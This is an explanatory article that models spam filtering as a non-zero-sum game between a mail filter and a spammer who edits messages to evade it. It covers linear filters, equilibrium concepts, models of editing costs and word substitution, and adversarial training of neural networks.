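# Spam filtering as a non-zero-sum game against an adversary who alters the spam

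## How can spam filtering be described as a game?

Spam filtering automatically separates unwanted bulk email from the mail that people want. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication intended for an indiscriminate target "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery", so the sender's effort to get past filters is part of the definition. Spam made up about 10% of all email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, according to a history by Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) in *Communications of the ACM*. By then almost every mail provider had a filter, so only a small fraction of spam reached readers.

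Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and providers change their filters in response. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, can describe this contest. We can also use it to ask which filter is best when the filter affects what mail arrives.

### A linear filter and its errors

A linear filter begins by turning a message into a list of numbers, its features. In the simplest scheme each word of a fixed vocabulary has one feature, equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. Each feature has a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The score of a message with features x is

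z = w·x + b

where w·x is the sum of the weights of the words present and b, the intercept, is a constant that is the same for every message. The filter blocks the message when z is above zero and delivers it otherwise. By convention spam is the positive class, with the label y = +1, and legitimate mail is the negative class, with y = -1.

Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of 2, "money" 1.5, "meeting" -1.5 and every other word zero, with an intercept of -1, and blocks any message that scores above zero. A message that offers "free money" scores 2 + 1.5 - 1 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer misspells "free" as "fr3e", which has no weight, the score drops to 0.5 and the message is still blocked. If he also adds the word "meeting", the score drops to -1 and the message goes through.

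A filter can err by delivering spam (a false negative) or by blocking legitimate mail (a false positive). Raising the intercept b makes the filter stricter, so it delivers less spam but blocks more legitimate mail. (Many filters, according to Cormack, instead compare the score with a threshold that users may be able to adjust. Lowering that threshold by one has the same effect as raising b by one.) In the example, however, a colleague's note containing "free" and "meeting" scores -0.5, which is higher than the altered spam at -1, so any intercept high enough to block the spam would also block the note. The filter can separate the two only with different weights.

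Blocking a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through. A reader can delete a stray advertisement in a second, but may never learn of a job offer that the filter quarantined. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that providers therefore set their filters to block a message only when the algorithm classifies it as almost certainly spam.

### Training, and why it fails against spammers

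Training is the search for weights that would have worked well on old mail. It starts from a collection of messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. A loss function turns the score of a message and its true label into a cost, which is low when the score agrees with the label and high when the score lies far on the wrong side of zero. For n messages, training looks for the w and b that make the following total as small as possible:

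ℓ(z₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(zₙ, yₙ) + (r/2)||w||²

Here ℓ is the loss function, and the last term is the regulariser, a penalty on large weights. The expression ||w||² is the sum of the squared weights, and r sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a rare word that happened to occur in two spam messages and no legitimate ones could get an enormous weight. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, also multiply each message's loss by a factor for its importance. They do this because a provider's business may depend on delivering legitimate mail, while a missed spam message mainly adds to processing and storage costs.

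A low total on old mail is useful only if future mail resembles it. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, give the usual form of this assumption, which is that training messages and future messages are drawn independently from the same distribution. The assumption may be harmless for a filter that sorts holiday photographs from documents, since nobody redesigns a photograph to pass as a document, but spammers do redesign their mail to pass as legitimate.

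Microsoft's early experience shows how quickly the assumption can fail. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman recount that the company had 20 users label their own mail by hand to train its first filters, then left the resulting filter unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long while. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add. In 2003, about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, used HTML character codes in place of letters to hide telltale words. Providers began to detect the trick, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Another trick, which splits a word with invisible HTML tags and is harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Spammers adapted to some techniques within a week of their introduction at Hotmail, even though those techniques had worked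 well on a broad range of past mail.

It is less clear how much the spammers gained. The same three researchers found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Yet in tests of old and new filters on old and new mail, performance did not differ materially with the age of the mail. They leave open whether spam was becoming harder to catch or spammers were merely rotating from one trick to another. Either way, the filter needs fresh examples, and by 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message.

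Frequent retraining helps when mail changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as a new product or a new season. Spam also changes because the spammer reacts to the filter's weights, so a provider that chooses different weights will receive different spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that learning methods for drifting data allow the source of the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. Their paper was the first to state the problem as a game. They claimed only that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet developed a systematic approach, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, also date the field's first work to this paper.

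### Players, moves and costs

A game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a cost for each player that depends on everyone's moves. Spam filtering can be described with two players. The filter, in practice a mail provider, chooses the weights and the intercept. The spammer chooses what altered spam to send in place of each original message. Brückner and colleagues merge all senders into a single player because they study competition between senders and recipients, not among senders. Legitimate senders don't try to disguise their messages, so the spammer's moves affect only the positive class, which is spam.

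In this game, the spammer uses evasion, altering messages that an already trained filter will classify. Evasion differs from poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data from which a filter learns. Zhou and colleagues regard evasion as easier and more practical, since poisoning often requires some privileged access to the training data.

The filter's cost is its loss on the mail that arrives, plus the regulariser. The spammer's cost is high when the filter blocks his messages and rises with the amount of editing he does. Each cost depends on both players' moves, so Brückner and Scheffer (2011) write in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that an optimal choice of weights, regardless of what the adversary does, is "not well-defined". A best response does have a clear meaning, which is the move that minimises a player's own cost given the other player's move.

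In a small example of the game, the filter can be lenient or strict, and the spammer can send plain or disguised spam. The first number in each cell of the table is the filter's loss, and the second is the spammer's. Lower is better, and the numbers are invented.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 4, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Strict filter | 1, 5 | 3, 4 |

Against plain spam, the filter loses 1 if it is strict and 4 if it is lenient. Against disguised spam, it loses 3 if it is strict and 5 if it is lenient. Strict is therefore its best response to either move. The spammer's best response depends on the filter. If the filter is lenient, he loses 1 with plain spam and 2 with disguised spam, so plain spam is better for him. If the filter is strict, he loses 5 with plain spam and 4 with disguised spam, so disguised spam is better.

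Only one pair of moves, a strict filter and disguised spam, has each player giving a best response to the other. It costs the provider 3 and the spammer 4. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can lower his cost by changing only his own move. An equilibrium need not be good for either player. Ordinary training on old, plain spam would also pick the strict filter here, but it would predict a cost of 1 for the provider, and the actual cost would be 3 once the disguised messages arrived.

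In a zero-sum game, one player's loss always equals the other's gain, so their payoffs add up to zero in every cell of the payoff table. A game whose payoffs add up to some other constant is equivalent, because subtracting that constant from one player's payoffs changes none of his choices. Cormack calls the purposes of spam and spam filters "diametrically opposed". Taken literally, that would make the game zero-sum, and the provider would follow a minimax strategy. He would work out the greatest damage the spammer could do under each set of weights, and choose the weights for which that damage is smallest.

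The game in the table is not zero-sum, because the two players' costs don't add up to the same total in every cell. The totals are 5 and 7 in the top row and 6 and 7 in the bottom row. When the filter is lenient, a switch from disguised to plain spam benefits both players, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. It lowers the filter's cost from 5 to 4 and the spammer's from 2 to 1.

### Three orders of play

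The table lists the payoffs for each outcome, but not the order in which the players move or what each player knows when they move. Researchers have studied three main arrangements, and "optimal weights" means something different in each.

In the first, the players take turns, as in the game Dalvi and colleagues set up. It starts with a filter trained on unaltered mail. The spammer makes his best response to that filter, the filter makes its best response to the altered spam, and so on. Optimal weights are then the best response to the spammer's latest move, and may stop being optimal as soon as he moves again. If the game reaches a point where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, that point is a Nash equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that the game will reach one.

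In the second arrangement, each player moves without knowing what the other has chosen. The filter's optimal weights are now its strategy in a Nash equilibrium. According to Brückner and colleagues, choosing these weights makes sense only if both players know both cost functions, both act rationally, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. If there are several equilibria and the players choose strategies from different ones, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either player.

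In the third, the filter commits first and the spammer sees it before he writes. This makes the filter the leader and the spammer the follower, and the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The optimal weights give the filter the lowest cost after the spammer has made his best response to them.

Which arrangement fits real mail depends mostly on how much the spammer can find out. Brückner and colleagues consider full knowledge a pessimistic assumption, since providers do not publish complete descriptions of their defences. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, prefer to let the filter move first, because it is already running when the spammer starts to modify his messages. Hotmail's history gives this view some support, since spammers opened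 accounts there and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. This was a slow but workable way to learn the filter's weights. The labels are also not fully settled, since Zhou and colleagues classify the game of Dalvi and his co-authors as having simultaneous moves, although its players take turns.

In the table, all three arrangements lead to a strict filter and disguised spam, but changing one number makes their outcomes differ. Suppose the provider's loss from a strict filter facing disguised spam is 4.5 instead of 3, perhaps because the filter now blocks more legitimate mail that resembles the disguised messages. Strict is still the best response to both plain spam (a loss of 1 rather than 4) and disguised spam (4.5 rather than 5). Players who move at once, or who take turns, therefore still end at strict and disguised, and the provider loses 4.5. A provider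 that commits first can reduce its loss to 4 by choosing the lenient filter, because the spammer then doesn't bother to disguise his mail. Committing to the strict filter would lead him to disguise it. The lenient choice is better only if the commitment holds, since a provider free to change its mind would switch to the strict filter once the plain spam arrived and lose only 1.

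## What does the spammer change, and what does it cost him?

The payoff table gave the spammer two moves, plain spam and disguised spam. A full model has to specify what counts as a disguise when a message is a list of word features, and how much disguise is worthwhile for the spammer.

### The move

Let x be an original message and x' the version that arrives. In the game Dalvi and colleagues define, x' may differ from x in any feature if the message is spam, but x' = x if it is legitimate. The spammer can change how probable a given message is among spam, but not the share of spam in the mail or the distribution of legitimate messages.

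The filter's total loss then has separate sums for the two classes, where Σ means "add up over":

Σ(legitimate) ℓ(w·x + b, −1) + Σ(spam) ℓ(w·x' + b, +1) + (r/2)||w||²

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, state the filter's problem this way, with a more general penalty on the weights. The sum over legitimate mail is the same as in ordinary training. In the sum over spam, the weights w set the score of each x' and influence which x' the spammer sends.

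The messages in both sums are old mail, since the provider has no other. The provider takes an old spam message, works out what the spammer would turn it into, and trains on the result, still labelled as spam. Papers describe this as the spammer altering the training data, which sounds like poisoning, but the threat is evasion, because the altered copy stands in for spam that he will send later. Brückner and Scheffer add that the altered sample "must not be mistaken for test data", because real future mail arrives only after both players have committed themselves.

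Dalvi and his co-authors explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the training set. Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in real mail, because a provider that retrains every week learns from spam that senders wrote to get past last week's filter. This does no harm as long as the labels are right. But Li and Vorobeychik point out that a provider that crowdsources its labels risks deliberate corruption of its data, though they don't model poisoning themselves.

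### One shift, many shifts, or flipped words

In Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla's 2010 model, the spammer adds a single vector α to every spam message, so that x' = x + α. The score of every spam message then changes by the same amount, w·α. The spammer chooses only one number for each word in the vocabulary, however much spam there is.

Applying the same shift α to every spam message can produce messages that could not exist. Take the filter from the earlier example, with weights of 2 for "free", 1.5 for "money" and -1.5 for "meeting", and an intercept of -1. Let α be -1 for "free", +1 for "meeting" and zero for everything else. The score of "free money" drops from 2.5 to -1, just as it would if the spammer had replaced "free" with "meeting". But a spam message that contains "money" and not "free" ends up with a value of -1 for "free", which is impossible because a message can't contain a word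 a negative number of times. A single shift is easier to defend as a description of how spam changes on average than of how each message changes.

Brückner and Scheffer give each spam message its own altered version, x', so the spammer can make small changes to a message that scores just above zero and large changes to a blatant one. But their method for finding the best filter requires that features can take any value, so the model lets the spammer delete six tenths of a word, which a real spammer can't do.

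In the models of Dalvi and colleagues and of Li and Vorobeychik, word features stay at 0 or 1, so a move is a list of words to add or delete. This is closest to real editing, but it makes the spammer's problem harder to solve. He needs the lowest-cost set of changes that lowers the score far enough, and the changes differ in both cost and effect. Dalvi and colleagues show that this problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They therefore round the scores to a grid, which gives an answer as precise as they like, though more precision takes more computing time.

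Benfield and colleagues (2024) have the spammer choose the parameters of a probability distribution instead of editing individual messages. The model then samples new spam from that distribution.

### Why only the spam may move

Suppose that legitimate mail shifted by the same α as the spam. A provider that knew α could keep its weights and change its intercept from b to b − w·α. The score of any message would then be

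w·(x + α) + b − w·α = w·x + b

which is the score it had before the shift. The filter would make the same decisions at the same loss, and the regulariser would stay the same because it penalises only w. The spammer would have paid for his edits and gained nothing.

When only the spam moves, this correction harms legitimate mail, as it did with the colleague's note in the earlier example. The provider has to change the weights instead so that w·α is closer to zero, which in practice means relying less on words the spammer can easily change.

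If legitimate mail does drift, say by a vector β, adjusting the intercept can compensate for β, so only the difference α − β is a problem for the filter. A new season that changes everyone's vocabulary in the same way is therefore much less of a problem than a small change that only spammers make.

Liu and Chawla's paper is inconsistent about which messages the spammer changes. In the text, he moves only the positive messages, but the formula shifts every message. Taken literally, the formula would let any filter with an intercept undo the spammer's move, so the version in the text is the sensible one.

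### The price of an edit

In Brückner and Scheffer's model, altering a message costs the spammer (ρ/2)||x' − x||², where ρ is the weight on editing and ||x' − x||² is the sum of the squared changes in all the features. If every feature is 0 or 1, each word added or deleted contributes 1 to this sum, so the cost is ρ/2 times the number of edits.

Squaring matters when features can take fractional values, because half a change then adds only a quarter as much squared distance as a whole one. The spammer therefore does best by making small changes to many words, in proportion to their weights. The smallest change that lowers the score of "free money" from 2.5 to zero, where the filter delivers it, removes 0.59 of "free" and 0.44 of "money" and adds 0.44 of "meeting", for a squared distance of about 0.74. If he can only add or remove whole words, he needs at least two edits, for a squared distance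 of 2. A model with continuous features can thus make evasion look easier than it is.

A linear cost avoids this discount for small changes. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek use a cost of aᵢ|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| for a change in feature i, so half the change costs half as much, and aᵢ can differ from word to word. Dalvi and his co-authors also give each feature its own cost, and they tried three schemes. In the first two, the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 unit per word in one and 0.1 units per character in the other. In the third, he can only replace words with synonyms, at 1 unit per replacement. Getting a message through is worth 20 units to him, so he will add at most 20 words in the first scheme, add at most 200 characters in the second, and make at most 20 replacements in the third. If a message would need more than that, he leaves it unchanged.

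They tested these schemes on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word and so has a linear score. With the lowest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, it missed 94 of the original messages. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add words freely, 477 when each added character counted against him, and 408 when he had to preserve his meaning by using only synonyms.

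In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the spammer weighs the cost of editing against the benefit of a lower score from the filter. Li and Vorobeychik also consider a spammer with a fixed budget. He looks for the lowest-cost version that the filter will deliver, and sends the original if that version exceeds his budget.

A provider cannot look up the price or the budget. Both measure distance from old spam, which the models treat as the message the spammer would ideally send. But much old spam was already disguised to get past an earlier filter, so the training data may never have contained the ideal message.

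### How much editing does the model predict?

Brückner and Scheffer did not impose the one-class restriction in their experiments, so a single player writes both spam and legitimate mail and incurs the same penalty for editing either. He wants low scores for all of it, since legitimate senders also want their mail delivered. They counted how many words this player would change in an average message after the filter's weights were set.

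| Editing price ρ | Added per spam message | Deleted per spam message | Added per legitimate message | Deleted per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the lowest price, spam gets more than ten times as many edits as legitimate mail. From a price of 64 upwards, legitimate mail hardly changes. Brückner and Scheffer explain that the sender and the recipient of a legitimate message want the same thing. A legitimate message usually has a low score already, so its sender has little to gain from editing it. The one-class restriction is therefore a good approximation to the model's unrestricted results, except at very low prices. Brückner and Scheffer suggest that newsletters may be an exception in practice, since their senders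 have to take care not to set off filters.

They describe the number of edits as inversely proportional to the price, but their counts fall much more slowly. When the price rises from 4 to 16, edits per spam message fall by only a third, from 32.2 to 21.5. Over the whole table, the price rises 256-fold and the edits fall about 19-fold. This may be partly because the filter chooses new weights at each price, so the spammer faces a different filter each time.

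The model's sender would make these edits, but nobody observed real spammers making them. The prices depend on how the experiment scaled its features and losses, so a price of 4 has no meaning outside that experiment.

### Does the message still sell anything?

A squared distance treats all words alike, so deleting "the" counts as much as deleting the product's name, although only the second deletion ruins the advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter his mail so much that it no longer helps sell his product. A separate penalty for each word could reflect this, but someone would have to set one for every word in the vocabulary, and the right penalty depends on the product being advertised.

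*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when nothing limits how the spammer changes a message. Google's language model BERT turned each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a linear classifier scored that list instead of word features. The spammer's loss was 0.869 for a paraphrase of a fake security alert and 0.443 for a string of meaningless letters, so a spammer who cared only about the filter would have sent the meaningless string.

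Their remedy is to limit how much the meaning can change. They measure the change by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the old list of numbers and the new one, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The paraphrase had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and the gibberish 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would allow the paraphrase but not the gibberish. Unlike a penalty on editing, the limit has no effect on changes until they exceed it, and then it forbids them. It is no easier to set than a penalty, though a provider could estimate it from pairs of original and altered spam. Benfield and colleagues think a provider is unlikely to have the originals, so they try several values.

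Benfield and his co-authors also compared filters trained with different models of the spammer, on email from 1993 to 2006 and on Amazon reviews. The filter based on Brückner and Scheffer's squared distance generally did worse than the one with the similarity limit, except on the 2006 email. On the reviews, it struggled to beat ordinary training. They suggest that squared distance may be poorly suited to this kind of text representation.

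The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation. A filter trained against a spammer with no limit on his edits also tended to beat the squared-distance filter on the email, so something other than the measure of distance may explain the gap. The reported results also use the best of several settings for each test year, which a provider could not have picked in advance.

### Swapping one word for another

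Distance can also overstate the spammer's costs. If he replaces "money" with "cash", a word-by-word count records one deletion and one addition, although the message keeps its meaning. Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). They group interchangeable words, such as synonyms or misspellings, and let the spammer swap words within a group at no cost.

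In simulated attacks on filters trained on email from the Enron corpus, evasion had a much lower cost under this cost function than under a plain distance, and the difference grew with the size of the groups. A spammer with a fixed budget can therefore evade the filter far more often than a distance-based model predicts.

Substitution is a particular problem for filters that use few features. Designers often keep only the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, because a filter with thousands of weights may fit chance patterns in its training data. Discarded words have a weight of zero, so if "money" has a weight of 1.5 and "cash" was discarded, replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by 1.5. The score would not change if the filter had kept both words with a weight of 1.5 each.

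Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier, two of them nonlinear, on between 5 and 1,000 of the 3,000 word features in the Enron data. Without an attacker, the error typically fell to a minimum at some number of features. That number tended to be higher with an attacker, whether he was penalized by how far the altered email was from the original or could swap words without penalty. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the filter's errors. Unpenalized swaps could raise the error further, particularly when words had many substitutes.

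A filter chosen for its accuracy on old mail is likely to use too few words, although the best number depends on what the spammer can do. Using more words increases the risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data.

The provider can also give each group a single feature, which is 1 if any of the group's words is present, so that swapping one of those words for another doesn't change the score. This worked well on the Enron data. It did relatively poorly on mail from the linguistics list, though ordinary training already had a fairly low error there. The method protects the filter only against substitutions that the provider thought of when it drew up the groups.

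## Why is the game not zero-sum, and when does that change the answer?

The spammer loses time and sales when he edits his spam, but the provider doesn't gain what he loses. Blocking legitimate mail hurts the provider without benefiting the spammer. Losses like these make the game non-zero-sum, but they don't always change which filter is best.

### Adding up the two costs

Call the three parts of the filter's cost S(w, x') for the altered spam, H(w) for legitimate mail and R(w) for the regulariser. Here w stands for the weights and the intercept together, and x' for all the altered messages. Then

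filter's cost = S(w, x') + H(w) + R(w)

Suppose that the spammer is purely hostile, meaning that he wants the filter's loss on spam to be as large as possible. He also pays T(x') for his edits, so

spammer's cost = −S(w, x') + T(x')

When we add the two costs, S cancels and the total is H(w) + R(w) + T(x'). This total is not constant. It rises when the filter does worse on legitimate mail, when the weights grow, and when the spammer edits more.

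### Terms that change no decision

H and R depend only on the filter's move. The spammer can't affect them, so subtracting H(w) + R(w) from his cost lowers the cost of all his options by the same amount and leaves his best response as it was. In the same way, a filter that takes x' as given has the same best response if we subtract T(x') from its cost. After both subtractions the costs are

filter: S(w, x') + H(w) + R(w) − T(x')

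spammer: −S(w, x') − H(w) − R(w) + T(x')

These always add up to zero. The best responses have not changed, so the original game has the same Nash equilibria as this zero-sum game.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, call two such games best-response equivalent. They use the same argument for a game in which false alarms harm only the defender. In their model, an attack does its damage whether or not the defender detects it, so any difference between the damage and the attacker's gain depends only on the attacker's move and doesn't affect the result. They acknowledge that ordinary spam blocking doesn't fit this assumption, since a blocked message never reaches the reader and earns the spammer nothing.

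The equivalence helps a provider that faces a hostile spammer and moves at the same time as he does. If the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, the provider can find its equilibrium weights by minimising the largest value that S + H + R − T can take. The provider also need not worry about the two players aiming for different equilibria. In a zero-sum game, combining one player's move from one equilibrium with the other player's move from another also gives an equilibrium. The regulariser leaves only one best set of weights against any given spam, so all the equilibria must have the same weights.

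### When one player commits first

A provider that commits to a filter first can't treat the altered spam x' as fixed, because the spammer chooses x' in response to the filter's weights w. The editing cost T(x') then depends on w through x', and subtracting it from the filter's cost would reward the provider for making the spammer edit more.

Suppose the filter's loss on a single spam message is −z, so a hostile spammer minimises z + (ρ/2)||x' − x||², where ρ sets the penalty for editing. His best response is x' = x − w/ρ, which lowers the score z by ||w||²/ρ and incurs a penalty of ||w||²/(2ρ). With the weights from the earlier example (2, 1.5 and −1.5), ||w||² is 8.5. If ρ is 4, the score of "free money" falls by 2.13, from 2.5 to 0.38, and the spammer's penalty is 1.06.

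A provider that commits first counts the whole increase of 2.13 in its loss. In the zero-sum version, it would subtract 1.06 for the spammer's expenses and so count only half the harm that large weights do. The zero-sum version therefore gives weights that are too large when the filter commits first, though it gives the right weights when both players move at once. Commitment can also benefit both players, as in the altered payoff table.

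If the spammer commits first, the filter's costs can affect which spam he chooses. Li and Vorobeychik describe Liu and Chawla's game as zero-sum with the spammer as leader. In such a game, the spammer gains from anything that raises the filter's cost, including its loss on legitimate mail. He would therefore choose his spam partly to make the filter block other people's messages, even if that didn't help his own get through. Few spammers have that aim, though someone who wanted to disrupt email might.

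### A spammer who wants his mail delivered

Most spammers want their mail delivered and don't care about the filter's loss. That indifference makes no difference if we count errors. On each spam message the filter loses 1 if it delivers the message and the spammer loses 1 if it doesn't, so the total is always 1. Brückner and colleagues consider these losses the obvious choice, but an error count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and their method requires smooth, convex losses. One of their replacements is the logistic loss, which gives the filter log(1 + e^−z) on spam and the spammer log(1 + e^z).

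The table compares this self-interested spammer with a hostile one, whose loss is −log(1 + e^−z). The last two columns give each spammer's gain, per unit, from a small reduction in the score.

| Score z | Filter's loss | Self-interested spammer's loss | Total of the two losses | Hostile spammer's gain | Self-interested spammer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (delivered) | 3.05 | 0.05 | 3.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
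| 0 (threshold) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 (blocked) | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The total now varies with the score, and subtracting terms can't make it constant. For that to work, the total would have to split into a part that depends only on the filter's move and a part that depends only on the spammer's. With the intercept fixed at zero, every message scores zero when all the weights are zero, so the spammer's part would have to be constant. An empty message scores zero under any weights, so the filter's part would have to be constant too. The total would then be constant, which it isn't. Multiplying one player's loss by a positive number, which changes none of that player's choices, doesn't help either, because the total still varies with z.

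The two spammers also edit different messages. Each stops editing a message when another change would lose him more than the lower score would gain him. The hostile spammer puts most of his effort into spam that already gets through, because the filter's loss grows fastest there. The self-interested spammer concentrates on blocked spam and has almost no reason to edit a message that scores −3.

This difference depends on edits being penalized in the spammer's payoff. Suppose instead that edits carry no penalty up to a fixed limit for each message, such as a maximum distance from the original. Both spammers prefer a lower score, so both lower it as far as the limit allows and send the same x'. The best filter against the hostile spammer is then also the best against the self-interested one, whether the filter moves first or the filter and spammer move at the same time.

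### Messages that matter more to one side

The two players may also disagree about which messages matter. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster's profit from stolen account details is not the inverse of a provider's aim of catching spam with almost no false positives. Their model lets each player assign its own weight to each message, which they note can keep the costs from being antagonistic even when the two loss functions mirror each other.

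For a hostile spammer who edits each message separately, unequal weights have less effect than this suggests. Let the provider give spam message i a weight of cᵢ and the spammer give it dᵢ. His cost for that message is

−dᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, +1) + (ρ/2)||x'ᵢ − xᵢ||²

where zᵢ is the score of the altered message. Multiplying the whole expression by cᵢ/dᵢ doesn't change which edit is best, and gives

−cᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, +1) + (ρcᵢ/2dᵢ)||x'ᵢ − xᵢ||²

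The spammer therefore behaves as if he shared the provider's weights and faced an editing penalty of ρcᵢ/dᵢ. If he gives a message twice the weight the provider does, he edits it as though the penalty were halved. When both sides move simultaneously, the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum game with a different editing penalty for each message. Brückner and colleagues use the same ratio of weights in their proof that the equilibrium is unique.

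Real spammers often write a template instead of editing messages separately. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers, fills in the template and sends out the copies. If one change to the template alters many messages, as in Liu and Chawla's model, those messages share a single editing cost, so we can't rescale each message on its own.

A hostile spammer has two messages with scores of −3 and 3, and must shift both scores by the same amount. If he gives each message a weight of 0.5, as the provider does, a small reduction in the scores gains him 0.50 per unit. If he gives the blocked message 0.9 and the delivered one 0.1, he gains only 0.14 per unit, so he changes the template much less. A larger penalty on editing could produce the same response to one filter, but a different filter would give the messages different scores and require a different penalty.

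### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

If a model lets features take any value and does not penalize the spammer for editing them, the minimax strategy produces a useless filter. Any non-zero weight would let the spammer raise the filter's loss without limit, so the only safe choice would be to set every weight to zero and ignore the content of messages. Worst-case models therefore have to limit or penalize the spammer's edits.

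Even with that correction, Brückner and colleagues call the worst-case assumption "overly pessimistic" when the two players' goals are not directly opposed. Dritsoula and her co-authors also consider it too pessimistic, although their own game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Li and Vorobeychik find zero-sum models too conservative, particularly when the loss is an upper bound on the number of errors. One such bound is the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − z) for a spam message with score z. If the spammer lowers a message's score from −3 to −4, the hinge loss rises from 4 to 5, but the reader gets the message either way. A filter trained against a hostile spammer gives up some accuracy elsewhere to prevent this harmless change.

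Tests on four collections of email give the objection some support. Brückner and Scheffer compared filters at many points in time and counted the statistically significant differences. Their filter for a hostile spammer did better than their filter for a self-interested spammer with a logistic loss 9 times and worse 48 times. It still did better than ordinary logistic regression, which assumes no adversary, 29 times and was never significantly worse.

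Part of the gap may come from the method rather than the pessimism. The hostile spammer's loss is not convex, so Brückner and Scheffer could not use the mathematical shortcut they used for their other filters. An older worst-case filter in the same tests, a support vector machine designed to withstand certain changes to its input, did better. It won 18 comparisons and lost 30 against the logistic version, and won 20 and lost 23 against a version whose spammer has a linear loss. But it won only 6 and lost 40 against the filter designed for simultaneous moves.

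What a worst-case filter offers in return is a guarantee. Let V be the smallest value to which the filter can hold the maximum of S + H + R − T, and suppose that the provider uses the weights that achieve it. Then for every x' the spammer might send,

S(w, x') + H(w) + R(w) ≤ V + T(x')

The provider's cost can exceed V by no more than T(x'), the cost that the model assigns to the spammer's edits. This bound holds even if the spammer is irrational or has an unforeseen aim, but it covers only the training messages and changes to them. Equilibrium weights have no such guarantee when the game is not equivalent to a zero-sum one. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the spammer departs from a Nash equilibrium, both players may do arbitrarily badly. They recommend their own model, in which the filter commits first, over a worst-case strategy when the provider can assume that the spammer rationally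 minimises a cost. The provider also has to know roughly what that cost is, which is difficult when "the spammer" stands for thousands of senders.

Some models are constant-sum from the start. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019), the filter maximises the probability that it blocks a spam message, and the spammer maximises the probability that the message gets through. These probabilities always add up to 1. The model limits editing and false positives instead of including them in the payoffs. The average squared change to a spam message may not exceed a fixed amount, and the filter must deliver at least a fixed share of legitimate mail. Neither limit depends on the other player's move, so the sum stays constant.

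Because Farokhi's players care about actual errors, a hostile spammer and one who wants his mail delivered have the same goal, and the charge of pessimism is much weaker. But the model makes the strong assumptions that the features in each class follow a normal distribution and that the spammer applies one linear transformation, plus random noise, to all his messages. Farokhi acknowledges that a spammer with more freedom could do more damage. Farokhi also tested the model on synthetic data and records of cardiovascular disease, not email.

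### When the loss only stands in for errors

A similar dispute has arisen in research on neural networks. In adversarial training, a network learns from inputs that a simulated attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Researchers usually describe this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to raise the error rate and the defender tries to lower it. Standard training methods can't work with an error count, so researchers replace it for both players with a smooth surrogate, such as the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

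*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that replacing the error with a surrogate suits only the defender. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who makes the surrogate small also keeps errors rare. But an attacker can raise the surrogate without causing any errors.

Their counterexample uses a classifier with, say, ten classes. One alteration leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, another class with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each. The classifier still gives the right answer, but its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. A second alteration gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The classifier is then wrong, yet its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the first alteration and fails to make the classifier err.

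Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The defender still minimises the surrogate loss, while the attacker maximises the margin by which some wrong class outscores the correct one. The attacker succeeds exactly when that margin is above zero, so his objective now matches his goal, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

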